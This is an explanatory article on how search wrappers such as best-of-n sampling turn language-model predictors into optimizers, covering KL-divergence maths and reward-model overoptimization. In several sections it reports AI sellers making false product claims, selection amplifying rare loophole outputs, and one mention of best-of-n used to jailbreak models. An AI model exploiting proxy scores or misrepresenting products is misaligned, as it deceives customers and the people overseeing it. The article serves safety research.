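# How search and agent loops turn predictive AI models into optimizers of outcomes

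## What is a predictor, and what changes when a search is wrapped around it?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, starts out as a text predictor. Its developers train it on a huge collection of human writing. At that stage, training rewards the model only for giving high probability to the text that actually comes next, regardless of what a reader later does with its output. But programmers often put such models inside larger programs that generate many outputs, score them, and keep or act on the best. Such a program can steer quite effectively toward a result in the world, even if the model inside it was never trained to. AI safety researchers study the combination because a program built around a harmless model is not necessarily harmless.

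Here, a "predictor" is a model trained to estimate what text is likely to come next, with no training on the effects of the text it produces.

### How a predictor writes an email

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of methods for generating text, write the probability of a whole output *y* given a prompt *x* as a product:

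$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position *t* and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Suppose the prompt asks for a sales email for a kettle. If the model gives "Dear" a 30% chance of being the first word, and "customer" a 40% chance of following "Dear", then 12% of its emails (0.3 × 0.4) will open with "Dear customer". Multiplying the probabilities through to the last token gives the probability of a whole email, which is usually tiny. The probabilities of all possible emails form the model's base distribution.

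A program generates an email by drawing a token at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, appending it, and running the model again to get probabilities for the next token, until the email ends. This procedure doesn't take sales into account, so two equally probable emails come out equally often, even if one would sell ten times as many kettles. Adding "make it persuasive" to the prompt shifts the probabilities toward persuasive emails, because they tend to follow such requests in human writing, but the program still uses whichever email it draws.

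A single email sampled from the model can read as though a keen salesperson wrote it. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) explains that humans are agents, so a model that samples from the statistics of human language often behaves like an agent by imitation. The people who wrote the sales emails in the training data chose their words to sell, and the model imitates some of that. But nobody has compared this email with its alternatives for this kettle and these customers.

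Imitating text can be a poor way to get clicks. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of subject lines for notification emails from Nextdoor, a social network for neighborhoods. Subject lines written by ChatGPT got 56% of the click rate of lines that simply repeated the first few words of the post the email was about, and more detailed prompts made little difference. ChatGPT is not a pure predictor, since OpenAI had also trained it on human feedback, but that feedback concerned following instructions in general, not clicks on Nextdoor.

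### The scorer, and what it misses

Now suppose the same model writes 1,000 kettle emails and estimates how well each would sell, and the one with the highest estimate is sent. The model hasn't changed, but it now has a wrapper, meaning any program around a model that samples, scores, selects or acts on its outputs. The usual name in the literature is "scaffold", which AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, defines as any structure that calls a language model as a subroutine. Welleck and colleagues give the example of a few lines of code that request five proofs by contradiction and five by induction, then have the model choose the best of the ten.

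The scorer is whatever ranks or accepts the outputs. It may be a reward model (a second model trained on human comparisons to predict which output people would prefer), a verifier (a check that accepts or rejects outputs, such as a set of software tests), or a result measured in the world.

Nextdoor's engineers later built a very small version of the email scheme. They trained a reward model on the clicks from their earlier experiments and used it to choose, for each post, between ChatGPT's subject line and the plain one. Visits rose by 1% and weekly active users by 0.4%. This is about as weak as a search can be, since it had only two candidates and a language model wrote only one of them. Still, it made ChatGPT's subject lines useful, although they had done worse than the plain ones when the company sent them everywhere.

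What a scorer measures (the proxy score) is rarely exactly what its designer wants (true quality). Welleck and colleagues describe two steps between them. A reward function stands in for users' notion of an acceptable output, and a learned scoring function stands in for the reward function.

Meta's advertising business shows how long such a chain can get. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a model whose ads lead to purchases. Purchases are too rare to give a clean signal, so they used clicks instead and trained a reward model to predict which of two ad texts would get more of them. They then trained the ad-writing model against that reward model. Selection therefore changed the model itself, whereas the kettle scheme only picks among a model's outputs. Even purchases would be a stand-in if the seller wants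 customers to be glad they bought the product.

The chain worked reasonably well in a ten-week trial with about 35,000 advertisers, where click rates were 6.7% higher than with a model that only imitated good ads. But the team had to penalize length because the ads otherwise came out too long. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people use it as a target.

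### Three things a score can depend on

The kettle seller has a choice of scorers, and the choice decides what sort of system the 1,000 emails belong to.

The score could depend only on the text. The program might count spelling mistakes, check that the price appears, and prefer emails under 150 words. This is selection, possibly quite strong, but what customers do doesn't affect it.

It could instead depend on predicted consequences, as in the scheme above, where the program estimates how many kettles each email would sell. A cheap way to estimate this is to have a language model play the customers. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) raises the possibility that firms could test a wide range of messages on simulated consumers and use the most effective.

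Or the seller could score the emails by their observed results, sending each one to a few hundred people, counting the sales, and then sending the one that sold the most to everyone else. *Using item recommendations and LLMs in marketing email titles* (2025) describes an experiment in which the online marketplace Mercari sent lapsed users emails with either a fixed template title or a title written by a language model, then compared opens, clicks and purchases. Such measurements become a scorer once someone uses them to choose which version to keep.

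If customers' tastes change overnight while the 1,000 emails stay the same, the spelling score doesn't change, the sales count changes immediately, and the sales forecast changes when someone refits it to new data. Nextdoor's system automates this refitting, with daily monitoring that triggers retraining of the reward model when users' preferences shift significantly.

A consequence optimizer is a whole system, wrapper and model together, that selects its behavior for its results in the world. An email program that ranks emails by predicted or observed sales is a consequence optimizer, but one that ranks them by spelling is not, however many it searches through. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) draws nearly the same distinction between objectives. It calls an objective "consequentialist" if it judges outcomes and "deontological" if it judges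 actions directly, as when developers train a system to copy what humans do. The paper also explains that consequentialist objectives are useful because a designer can reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. Similarly, the kettle seller can get a better email than anyone at the company knows how to describe.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) stresses that predicting consequences is not enough to make a system an optimizer of them. A model can forecast what an action would lead to without choosing its forecast for the effect the forecast will have. For example, "This email would sell 40 kettles" is a claim about the world that is either true or false. Optimization begins when a program compares the forecasts for several emails and sends this one because its predicted sales are the highest.

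Reward models fall between scoring a text's features and predicting its consequences. A reward model reads only the text, but it estimates a human reaction to that text. Its score is close to a judgment of the writing if the humans were paid raters judging which email is clearer, and close to a sales forecast if they were customers who clicked or didn't, as at Nextdoor and Meta. Even with paid raters, the score still partly predicts an effect on the reader, because an email can please a rater without being any clearer. Bengio and colleagues accordingly describe training on human feedback as rewarding outputs for their downstream effects on the evaluators.

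### What the wrapper adds

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Advanced nonagent*, breaks a standard agent's work into five steps: observing the world, modeling it, forecasting the effects of possible actions, choosing among those actions by their effects, and acting. A predictor does some of the modeling and can supply forecasts if asked the right question. Adding a scorer for consequences lets the system choose actions by their effects. How much of the rest the system can do depends on the wrapper, which has three main designs.

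Best-of-n sampling draws *n* complete outputs from the model and keeps the one with the highest score. The kettle scheme is best-of-n with *n* = 1,000.

Tree search builds an output in stages, scoring the unfinished versions and extending the promising ones. For the kettle, the program might generate fifty opening lines, keep the best five, and write several continuations of each.

In an agent loop, a program repeatedly prompts the model for an action, carries it out, and includes the result in the next prompt. For example, a sales agent could send a batch of emails, read the sales figures, and use them to write the next batch.

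### Why a loophole needs a ranking

A loophole is a way to score well that the designer did not intend and would reject. An obvious loophole for the kettle emails is to promise a lifetime guarantee that the seller does not offer.

A predictor will occasionally write that email, because human advertisers have written many like it. Suppose it does so once in 1,000 emails. A seller who samples one email then has a 0.1% chance of sending the false guarantee, and this error is unrelated to whether the guarantee increases sales. Now suppose the seller's program samples 1,000 emails and sends the one with the highest predicted sales, and that the false guarantee outranks every honest email. The program will send the false guarantee if at least one of the 1,000 emails contains it, which has a probability of $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%.

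The difference comes from ranking the emails with a scorer that favors false guarantees. The base distribution is the same in both cases, and drawing more emails doesn't change the odds on its own. A seller who draws 1,000 emails and sends one at random still has a 0.1% chance of sending a false guarantee. A scorer that reliably caught false guarantees would reduce that chance to zero.

Some experimental evidence supports the kettle story, though the effect is small. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, write pairs of sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon. Another language model played twenty customers, who picked the pitch they preferred, and El and Zou trained the Llama model on the winning pitches and the customers' stated reasons. The trained model then beat the original in about 56% of comparisons, and real people preferred its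 pitches at nearly the same rate. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or roughly one extra pitch in 300.

With a second model, Qwen3 8B, the same method raised the win rate by only half a percentage point, while misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.27%. This result fits the loophole explanation less well. If false claims had spread because they sell, sales should have risen with them, so some of the increase in misrepresentation may be a side effect of the training. Results from other simulated markets are consistent with the Llama result. In those surveyed in *Toolflation* (2026), AI sellers told to beat a rival claimed features that their products lacked, even when they were also told to be honest.

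### What "non-agentic" describes

Some researchers want to build powerful predictors and keep them free of goals. The best-developed proposal is Scientist AI, from the research organization LawZero. It centers on a predictor whose training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions. Any goal-seeking happens in a separate scaffold, which the predictor checks. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a scaffold that proposes installing a software patch, and a predictor that estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new vulnerability.

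In that design, "non-agentic" describes only the model itself. If a program uses the same predictor to rank plans by their forecast results, the combined system optimizes consequences. Bengio and colleagues accept this. Their safety argument concerns goals that might arise inside the predictor, and they state that it does not rule out using the predictor in an agentic system. Fornasiere and colleagues write that a model of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor, but that scaffolding can "easily" make it goal-directed.

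They name further training as another way to turn a predictor into an optimizer, and nearly every developer has used it. Developers had also trained most of the models people used in 2026 on outcomes, so those models were not strictly predictors. Jiang and colleagues call the training that follows text prediction critical to virtually all prominent language models. This training often rewards answers that human raters like, and LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* objects that training a model to please amounts to training it to "care" about the consequences of its outputs. Other developers reward answers that a program can verify as correct, as in the final stage of training for the model described in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026).

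One reason for the extra training is that pure predictors make poor agents. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows that a predictor chooses each action as if its later actions will be mediocre, like those of the people in its data, and so is too cautious. Retraining the model on its own actions and their results fixes this, but the model is then no longer a pure predictor. So when a wrapped model like this exploits a loophole, the fault may lie in the search around it or in habits from its training. A kettle seller who samples 1,000 emails from a commercial model adds a second round of selection to the one the developer has already done.

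## How does best-of-n sampling turn a predictor into an optimizer, and how strong is it?

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest of the three wrappers. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes it as drawing *n* outputs independently for the same prompt, scoring each one, and returning the one with the highest score. The scorer alone determines what the method optimizes for. If the kettle seller reversed the sign of the sales forecasts, the method would select the email with the lowest original forecast from the same 1,000 drafts.

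Best-of-n's choice depends only on the order of the scores. Sriraman and Block (2026) point out in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that multiplying every score by a positive constant doesn't change the choice. If the forecast doubled all the sales figures, best-of-n would still pick the same email.

### The distribution after selection

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability of each output after selection, assuming that no two outputs have the same score. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than output *y*, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The difference between them is $p(y)$, the probability of *y* in the base distribution. All *n* draws score no higher than *y* with probability $F(y)^n$. Subtracting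 the cases where all of them score strictly lower leaves the cases where *y* wins:

$$\pi_n(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

If a model writes a particular email once in 1,000 samples, and that email outscores 90% of the model's emails, best-of-16 sampling raises its probability from 0.1% to 0.33%. With *n* = 1,000, the probability falls to practically zero because a better email nearly always turns up. In general, best-of-16 raises the probability of roughly the top 17% of outputs and lowers that of the rest, while best-of-1,000 raises the probability of only the top 0.7%.

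Best-of-*n* sampling can make an output at most *n* times as likely as it is in a single draw. The program can only return an email it has drawn, and the chance of drawing *y* at least once in *n* attempts is at most $n \times p(y)$. The same limit applies to any group of outputs, such as all the emails that contain a false guarantee. The limit is useful for safety because it holds for every scorer, however bad. If a model makes some dangerous suggestion once in a million outputs, best-of-100 will return it at most once in 10,000 runs.

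### How rare behavior becomes common

The highest-ranked outputs come close to this limit. If the model produces a top-scoring output with probability *p*, the program returns it whenever it appears among the *n* draws, which happens with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. The model writes the false guarantee once in 1,000 emails, so the program returns it about 10% of the time at *n* = 100, nearly a hundredfold increase. This rises to the earlier figure of 63% at *n* = 1,000 and to over 99% at *n* = 5,000. As a rule of thumb, *n* has to exceed 1/*p* before the program is likely to find a top-scoring output.

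So a tester who reads a few dozen of the model's emails will probably never see the behavior that the wrapped system shows most of the time. Beirami and colleagues cite work that exploits this by using best-of-n to jailbreak models, which means getting outputs that their developers trained them not to give. The attacker only needs a scorer that ranks those outputs highest.

### Measuring the pressure in nats

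Researchers usually measure the strength of selection by the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence between the new distribution and the base distribution:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_n \,\|\, p) = \sum_y \pi_n(y) \log \frac{\pi_n(y)}{p(y)}$$

The KL divergence is the logarithm of the factor by which selection has changed an output's probability, averaged over the outputs that the program returns. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a simple case in which a program keeps drawing until an output falls in some chosen set. The KL divergence is then minus the logarithm of that set's probability before selection. Requiring an output from the top 1% therefore gives a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

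For best-of-n, the standard formula is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula follows from describing each output by its percentile *u* in a ranking of the model's outputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. A single draw is equally likely to land at any percentile, whereas the best of *n* draws has density $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-*n* draws, which is log *n* plus (*n* − 1) times the average of log *u*. That average is −1/*n*, so the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

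The table shows what the formula implies. Its last column assumes that the scores of the model's outputs follow a bell curve.

| *n* | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of returning a top-scoring output that the model writes once in 1,000 samples | Average score, in standard deviations above the model's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.6% | 1.8 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 9.5% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% | 3.2 |
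| 60,000 | 10.0 | over 99.9% | 4.3 |

Going from 16 samples to 60,000 takes 3,750 times as much computation but multiplies the average score by only about 2.4. A cleverer method couldn't do much better with the same KL divergence. Mroueh (2024) proves in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that if the scores have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, a KL divergence of *K* can raise the average score by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, where σ is the standard deviation of that curve. Best-of-1,000 has a KL divergence of 5.9 nats, for which the limit is 3.4 standard deviations, and it raises the average score by 3.2.

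Another common measure is the win rate, or how often the selected output beats a fresh draw from the model. Beirami and colleagues show that it is at most *n*/(*n* + 1), since the fresh draw has one chance in *n* + 1 of being the best of all *n* + 1 outputs. For best-of-16 this limit is already 94%, so a larger *n* can raise it only slightly. All of these gains are in the proxy score, and true quality can fall while they continue.

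### When the formula is only an upper bound

Many papers treated the formula as exact until Beirami and colleagues showed that in general it is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-*n* can at most raise the better output's probability from 1/2 to 1, so the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats at *n* = 1,000 and keeps growing with *n*.

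The formula fails here because the same outputs are drawn repeatedly. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For a long email, where even the most likely version might have a probability of one in a billion, the error at *n* = 1,000 is at most 0.002 nats. For short factual answers, the error can be large. When Beirami and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already quite inaccurate at around 20 samples.

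Tied scores have a similar effect. Mroueh proves that the formula is exact when scores vary continuously and no two outputs share a score, and that it remains an upper bound under weaker conditions that allow ties. Pass/fail verifiers are the most common source of ties. If 10% of a model's programs pass the tests, and the wrapper picks at random among those that pass, the KL divergence cannot exceed log 10, or 2.3 nats. Once one program has passed, further draws add no optimization pressure, because all passing programs get the same score.

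### The link to reinforcement learning

Developers who want more pressure usually turn to reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine its output) so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. To keep the model close to its starting point, they often subtract a penalty for KL divergence. Training then aims for the distribution π that maximizes

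$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p)$$

where *r*(*y*) is the score and β sets the strength of the penalty. The exact solution is the exponentially tilted distribution:

$$\pi^*_\beta(y) = \frac{p(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here *Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each output's base probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. With β = 1, if one email scores two points higher than another, its probability relative to the other increases by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A smaller β means stronger optimization.

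Sampling directly from this distribution is impractical because choosing even one token would require a sum over every possible continuation of the text (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*). Reinforcement learning approximates the tilted distribution by training the model, and best-of-n does so by drawing many samples.

The approximation becomes exact if the score is replaced with log *u*, the logarithm of the output's percentile. The density $nu^{n-1}$ equals $n\,e^{(n-1)\log u}$, which is a tilted distribution with log *u* as the score and β = 1/(*n* − 1). Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, likewise find that best-of-n is essentially equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback with a transformed reward that preserves the order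 of the outputs. With the original scores, the match is exact only in special cases. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that for a single token the two distributions coincide only if the scores follow a shifted exponential.

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved that best-of-n and the tilted distribution become equivalent as the text gets longer, provided that *n* grows exponentially with the permitted KL divergence. They assumed that each token is independent of the others, which is false of language. Balasundaram and Rameshwar removed that assumption, but their proof still requires the score to be a sum of local scores along the text. A forecast of how many kettles an email will sell probably isn't such a sum, since one false sentence can change the effect of all the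 rest.

For short outputs and small *n*, best-of-n can fall noticeably short of the best trade-off between score and KL divergence. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example with only three possible outputs, where the gap remains clear until *n* reaches about 50. The paper proposes choosing randomly among the *n* draws, with weights that rise exponentially with the score, instead of always taking the top one. The distance to the tilted distribution then shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. Khalaf and colleagues keep the top draw but randomize *n* itself, which comes within 0.007 nats of the tilted distribution if the scores are uniformly distributed.

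The difference matters most for outliers. Suppose one email in a million gets an absurdly high sales forecast and all the others score about the same. With a small enough β, the tilted distribution gives that email a 50% probability, at a KL divergence of 6.2 nats. Best-of-1,000 has a KL divergence of at most 5.9 nats and returns that email at most 0.1% of the time. Best-of-n depends only on the ranking of the scores, which protects it somewhat against a scorer that is occasionally wildly wrong.

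Actual training runs also differ from the ideal solution. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare methods. Best-of-n searches close to the original model, whereas each reinforcement learning step starts from the model produced by the previous step. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence in their runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

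### What best-of-n needs, and what it can't reach

Best-of-n needs no training and no goal inside the model. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) notes that sampling methods that need only a model's outputs work even when its weights are private, and best-of-n is one of these methods. A seller can also change the system's aim in minutes. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) lists as an advantage that only the reward model needs updating when preferences change. You therefore can't tell what the whole system optimizes for by inspecting the language model, since an honest seller and a dishonest one can use identical weights.

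However, the effects of best-of-n are unusually easy to forecast. OpenAI describes a way to estimate the results for many values of *n* from a single pool of the model's ordinary outputs. The seller could use this to estimate how often best-of-100 would send a false guarantee before switching it on. But a pool of 1,000 emails would probably miss a behavior that occurs once in 100,000.

The main limitation of best-of-n is that the amount of optimization grows only logarithmically with the number of samples. At large *n*, doubling the samples adds only 0.69 nats. Faria and Smith relate this to reinforcement learning by showing that, under strong assumptions, best-of-n behaves like the tilted distribution with a penalty β of roughly $\sigma/\sqrt{2\log n}$, where σ is the spread of the scores. By that estimate, going from 16 samples to 1,000 is like weakening the penalty by only about a third.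 OpenAI therefore considers best-of-n suitable only for small amounts of optimization. In its summarization experiments, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall, and best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach the same point.

Longer texts require far more samples. Suppose the seller wants to shift the writing by an average of 0.1 nats per token. Over 100 tokens, the total shift is 10 nats, which would take about 60,000 samples. Over 200 tokens, it is 20 nats, which would take about 1.3 billion. Wrappers that select at every step, instead of once at the end, avoid some of this extra sampling.

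Best-of-n also can't return anything the model doesn't write. A language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text, so in practice the limit is how many draws are needed. If the ideal kettle email has a probability of one in a trillion, 1,000 draws have about a one in a billion chance of including it. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) call the relevant property coverage, meaning roughly how much probability the model already gives to good responses. Sriraman and Block prove that even with a perfect scorer, matching a distribution that makes good outputs up to *M* times as likely can take roughly *M* draws.

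Small searches can still be effective in practice. OpenAI built WebGPT to answer questions by browsing the web, and reports that the best-of-64 version outperformed the version trained with reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because 64 attempts could visit many more websites. Even best-of-4 made people significantly more likely to prefer WebGPT's answers.

### Where developers use it

Huang and colleagues described best-of-n in 2025 as one of the most widely used ways to improve a model's answers without retraining it. Sriraman and Block wrote in March 2026 that using extra computation when answering, including parallel sampling, has led to major advances in mathematics and coding. The scorer depends on the task. For code, a wrapper can run several attempts against a set of tests and keep one that passes. Open-ended answers have no such check, so the standard practice is to use a learned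 reward model to choose among them.

Developers also use best-of-n to make training data. Meta trained Llama 2 (2023) on outputs selected by best-of-n, and later researchers have worked on training models to reproduce the best-of-n distribution in a single draw. Reinforcement learning for long reasoning also relies on parallel sampling, because it estimates the reward signal from many attempts.

Training a model on its own selected outputs can make optimization grow faster than the logarithm of the number of draws. If a model learned to imitate its best-of-16 outputs perfectly, best-of-16 on the new model would be equivalent to best-of-256 on the original. Four rounds of best-of-16 would be equivalent to best-of-65,536, or about 10 nats, and would take 64 draws per prompt plus the compute for training. Real imitation is imperfect, so these figures are an ideal case.

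## Does stronger selection against a reward model make answers worse?

Every extra draw in best-of-n raises the average proxy score. True quality usually rises too at first, but in most experiments it then stalls or falls, a stage researchers call overoptimization. The kettle seller would reach it when drawing more emails still raises the sales forecast but no longer sells more kettles.

Finding the peak with human raters is expensive because they have to judge enough winning answers at each value of *n* to reveal small differences. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by replacing the raters with a second reward model. Later researchers have largely built on their experiment.

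### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues started with a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on human preferences. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as true quality. A language model wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and the answer with the higher gold score counted as the preferred one. Of the resulting 100,000 comparisons, the team used 90,000 to train new reward models, called proxies, and kept the rest for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The team then ran best-of-n with each proxy as the scorer and checked the gold scores of the winning answers.

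In the kettle example, the gold score corresponds to actual sales, and the proxy score to a forecast from a model trained on many pairs of emails, each labeled with the one that sold more. Both scorers are programs, so measuring "true" quality at *n* = 1,000 requires only computation.

Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose and then fell as *n* grew. It closely followed this formula:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

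Here *R* is the gain in gold score over a single draw, in standard deviations. The constant *a* sets how fast quality improves at first, and *b* sets how fast further selection reduces that improvement. Both depend on the reward model.

A formula with two adjustable constants can fit many curves after the fact, so Gao and colleagues tested theirs on new data. They had chosen it using runs up to *n* = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it accurately predicted the results of best-of-60,000, or about 10 nats. The proxy score kept rising roughly in proportion to *d*, but they found no formula that fit it well enough to extrapolate.

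### Where true quality peaks

The formula is a parabola in *d*, and completing the square shows where its top is:

$$R(d) = \frac{a^2}{4b} - b\left(d - \frac{a}{2b}\right)^2$$

Quality peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b*, where the gain is *a*²/4*b*. This is half of what the gain would have been at that point, *a*²/2*b*, if quality had kept improving at its initial rate.

If *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25 (values invented for illustration), the peak is at *d* = 2, or 4 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about *n* = 147.

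| *n* | KL divergence (nats) | *d* | Gain in true quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few draws. Four draws give 64% of the largest possible gain and sixteen give 90%. Going well past the peak does little harm, since a seller who draws 1,000 emails instead of 147 loses only 5% of the gain. The whole gain disappears at twice the peak's *d*, which is four times its KL divergence. Because KL divergence grows with the logarithm of *n*, reaching that point takes roughly the fourth power of the peak *n*, divided by 20. In the toy case that is 24 million draws per email, which would be too expensive.

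The peak is also very sensitive to the quality of the reward model. If *b* were 0.125 instead of 0.25, the peak would move from 147 draws to 24 million, and the gain there would double. A developer with a better reward model might therefore never draw enough samples to see quality fall, while with a worse one it could fall within a few dozen draws. If *b* were 0.5, for example, the peak would come at *d* = 1, which best-of-n reaches between *n* = 6 and *n* = 7.

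These smooth curves are averages, and results on single questions are much more erratic. Gao and colleagues print the winning answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With one draw, the answer was a rambling passage about mussels. Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", the traditional answer. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes, which got a much higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) and a much lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). Best-of-30,000 returned a statement that potholes let water in and damage vehicles. Hardly anyone would accept this as a solution to the riddle, but it beat the sponge on both scores, so the gold model was wrong too.

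### What moves the peak

Gao and colleagues varied the size of the reward model while keeping its training data and the language model fixed. Larger reward models gave higher peaks and smoothly decreasing values of *b*. Both constants changed roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. A developer could therefore test a few small reward models and estimate when stronger selection against a larger one would start to make answers worse.

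More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, though less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance at predicting which answer the gold model preferred. Training on the same comparisons repeatedly made little difference. On a measure of prediction error where guessing scores 0.693, one pass over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655. A kettle seller with 1,500 comparisons would therefore have a reward model that barely beat guessing, and using it for best-of-1,000 would mean picking an email nearly at random. The exact threshold may be specific to this experiment. Larger reward models didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons to reach it, which contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal results.

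The size of the language model had little effect on how soon selection made answers worse, even though a better writer could plausibly find the reward model's weak spots sooner. True quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same too. The larger model gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with. The comparison covered only two sizes, so it is weak evidence about much larger models.

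Reinforcement learning against the same reward models also led to overoptimization, with a slightly different curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Setting the slope to zero puts this peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The constants differ from those for best-of-n, and the formula can't be right for very small *d*, where its slope becomes infinite. Although reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n, the two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score for the same gain in the gold score, but its gold score eventually peaked somewhat higher.

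In these experiments, a KL penalty raised the proxy score reached at a given KL divergence but did not improve the gold score, so it worked much like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

### How much selection the data can support

The 2022 experiments gave no formula for the effect of data size. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) provides one, based on a larger version of the same set-up. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. The team paired these answers into 300,000 comparisons and trained separate proxies on anywhere from 600 comparisons to the full set. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts,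 with *n* up to 8,192 (about 8 nats), and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached at any *n*.

This peak grew in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where *M* is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxies, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation between them, compared with 80.3% for a formula proportional to $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for one proportional to *M*. The pattern also held when the researchers replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting, the ideal form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

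Growth of this kind is very slow. On the fitted curve, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes from the first 10,000 or so, and the other half takes the remaining 290,000. The exact form of the curve is less certain. Plain log *M* fitted the smallest proxies almost as well (99.0%), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. With clean labels, the square root fitted the two larger proxies better.

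Aouad and colleagues also derive the formula from a simple mathematical model. Suppose that the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A set of *M* comparisons mentions at most 2*M* answers. About any other answer the data contain no information, so choosing one gives average quality. At best, then, a system can find the best relevant answer among those 2*M*. The highest of *N* draws from a bell curve lies about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean. Together with the limit that KL divergence places on any gain, this gives

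$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where *K* is the KL divergence and *p* is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If *p* were 1%, 600 comparisons could support as much KL divergence as about 34 draws produce, and 300,000 comparisons could support as much as about 16,000 draws produce. Drawing more than that would not raise the limit. The researchers therefore recommend letting the KL divergence grow with log(*pM*), which for best-of-n means increasing the number of draws roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

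The assumption that answers are independent is unrealistic. A reward model trained on customers' rejection of one pushy email can give low scores to similar emails it has never seen, whereas the mathematical model treats every new email as unrelated to the earlier ones. The gold scores also weren't quite bell-shaped for the four prompts the researchers examined, with a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones. The evidence for the formula is therefore mainly its fit to the experiments, and the derivation is a plausible explanation of that fit.

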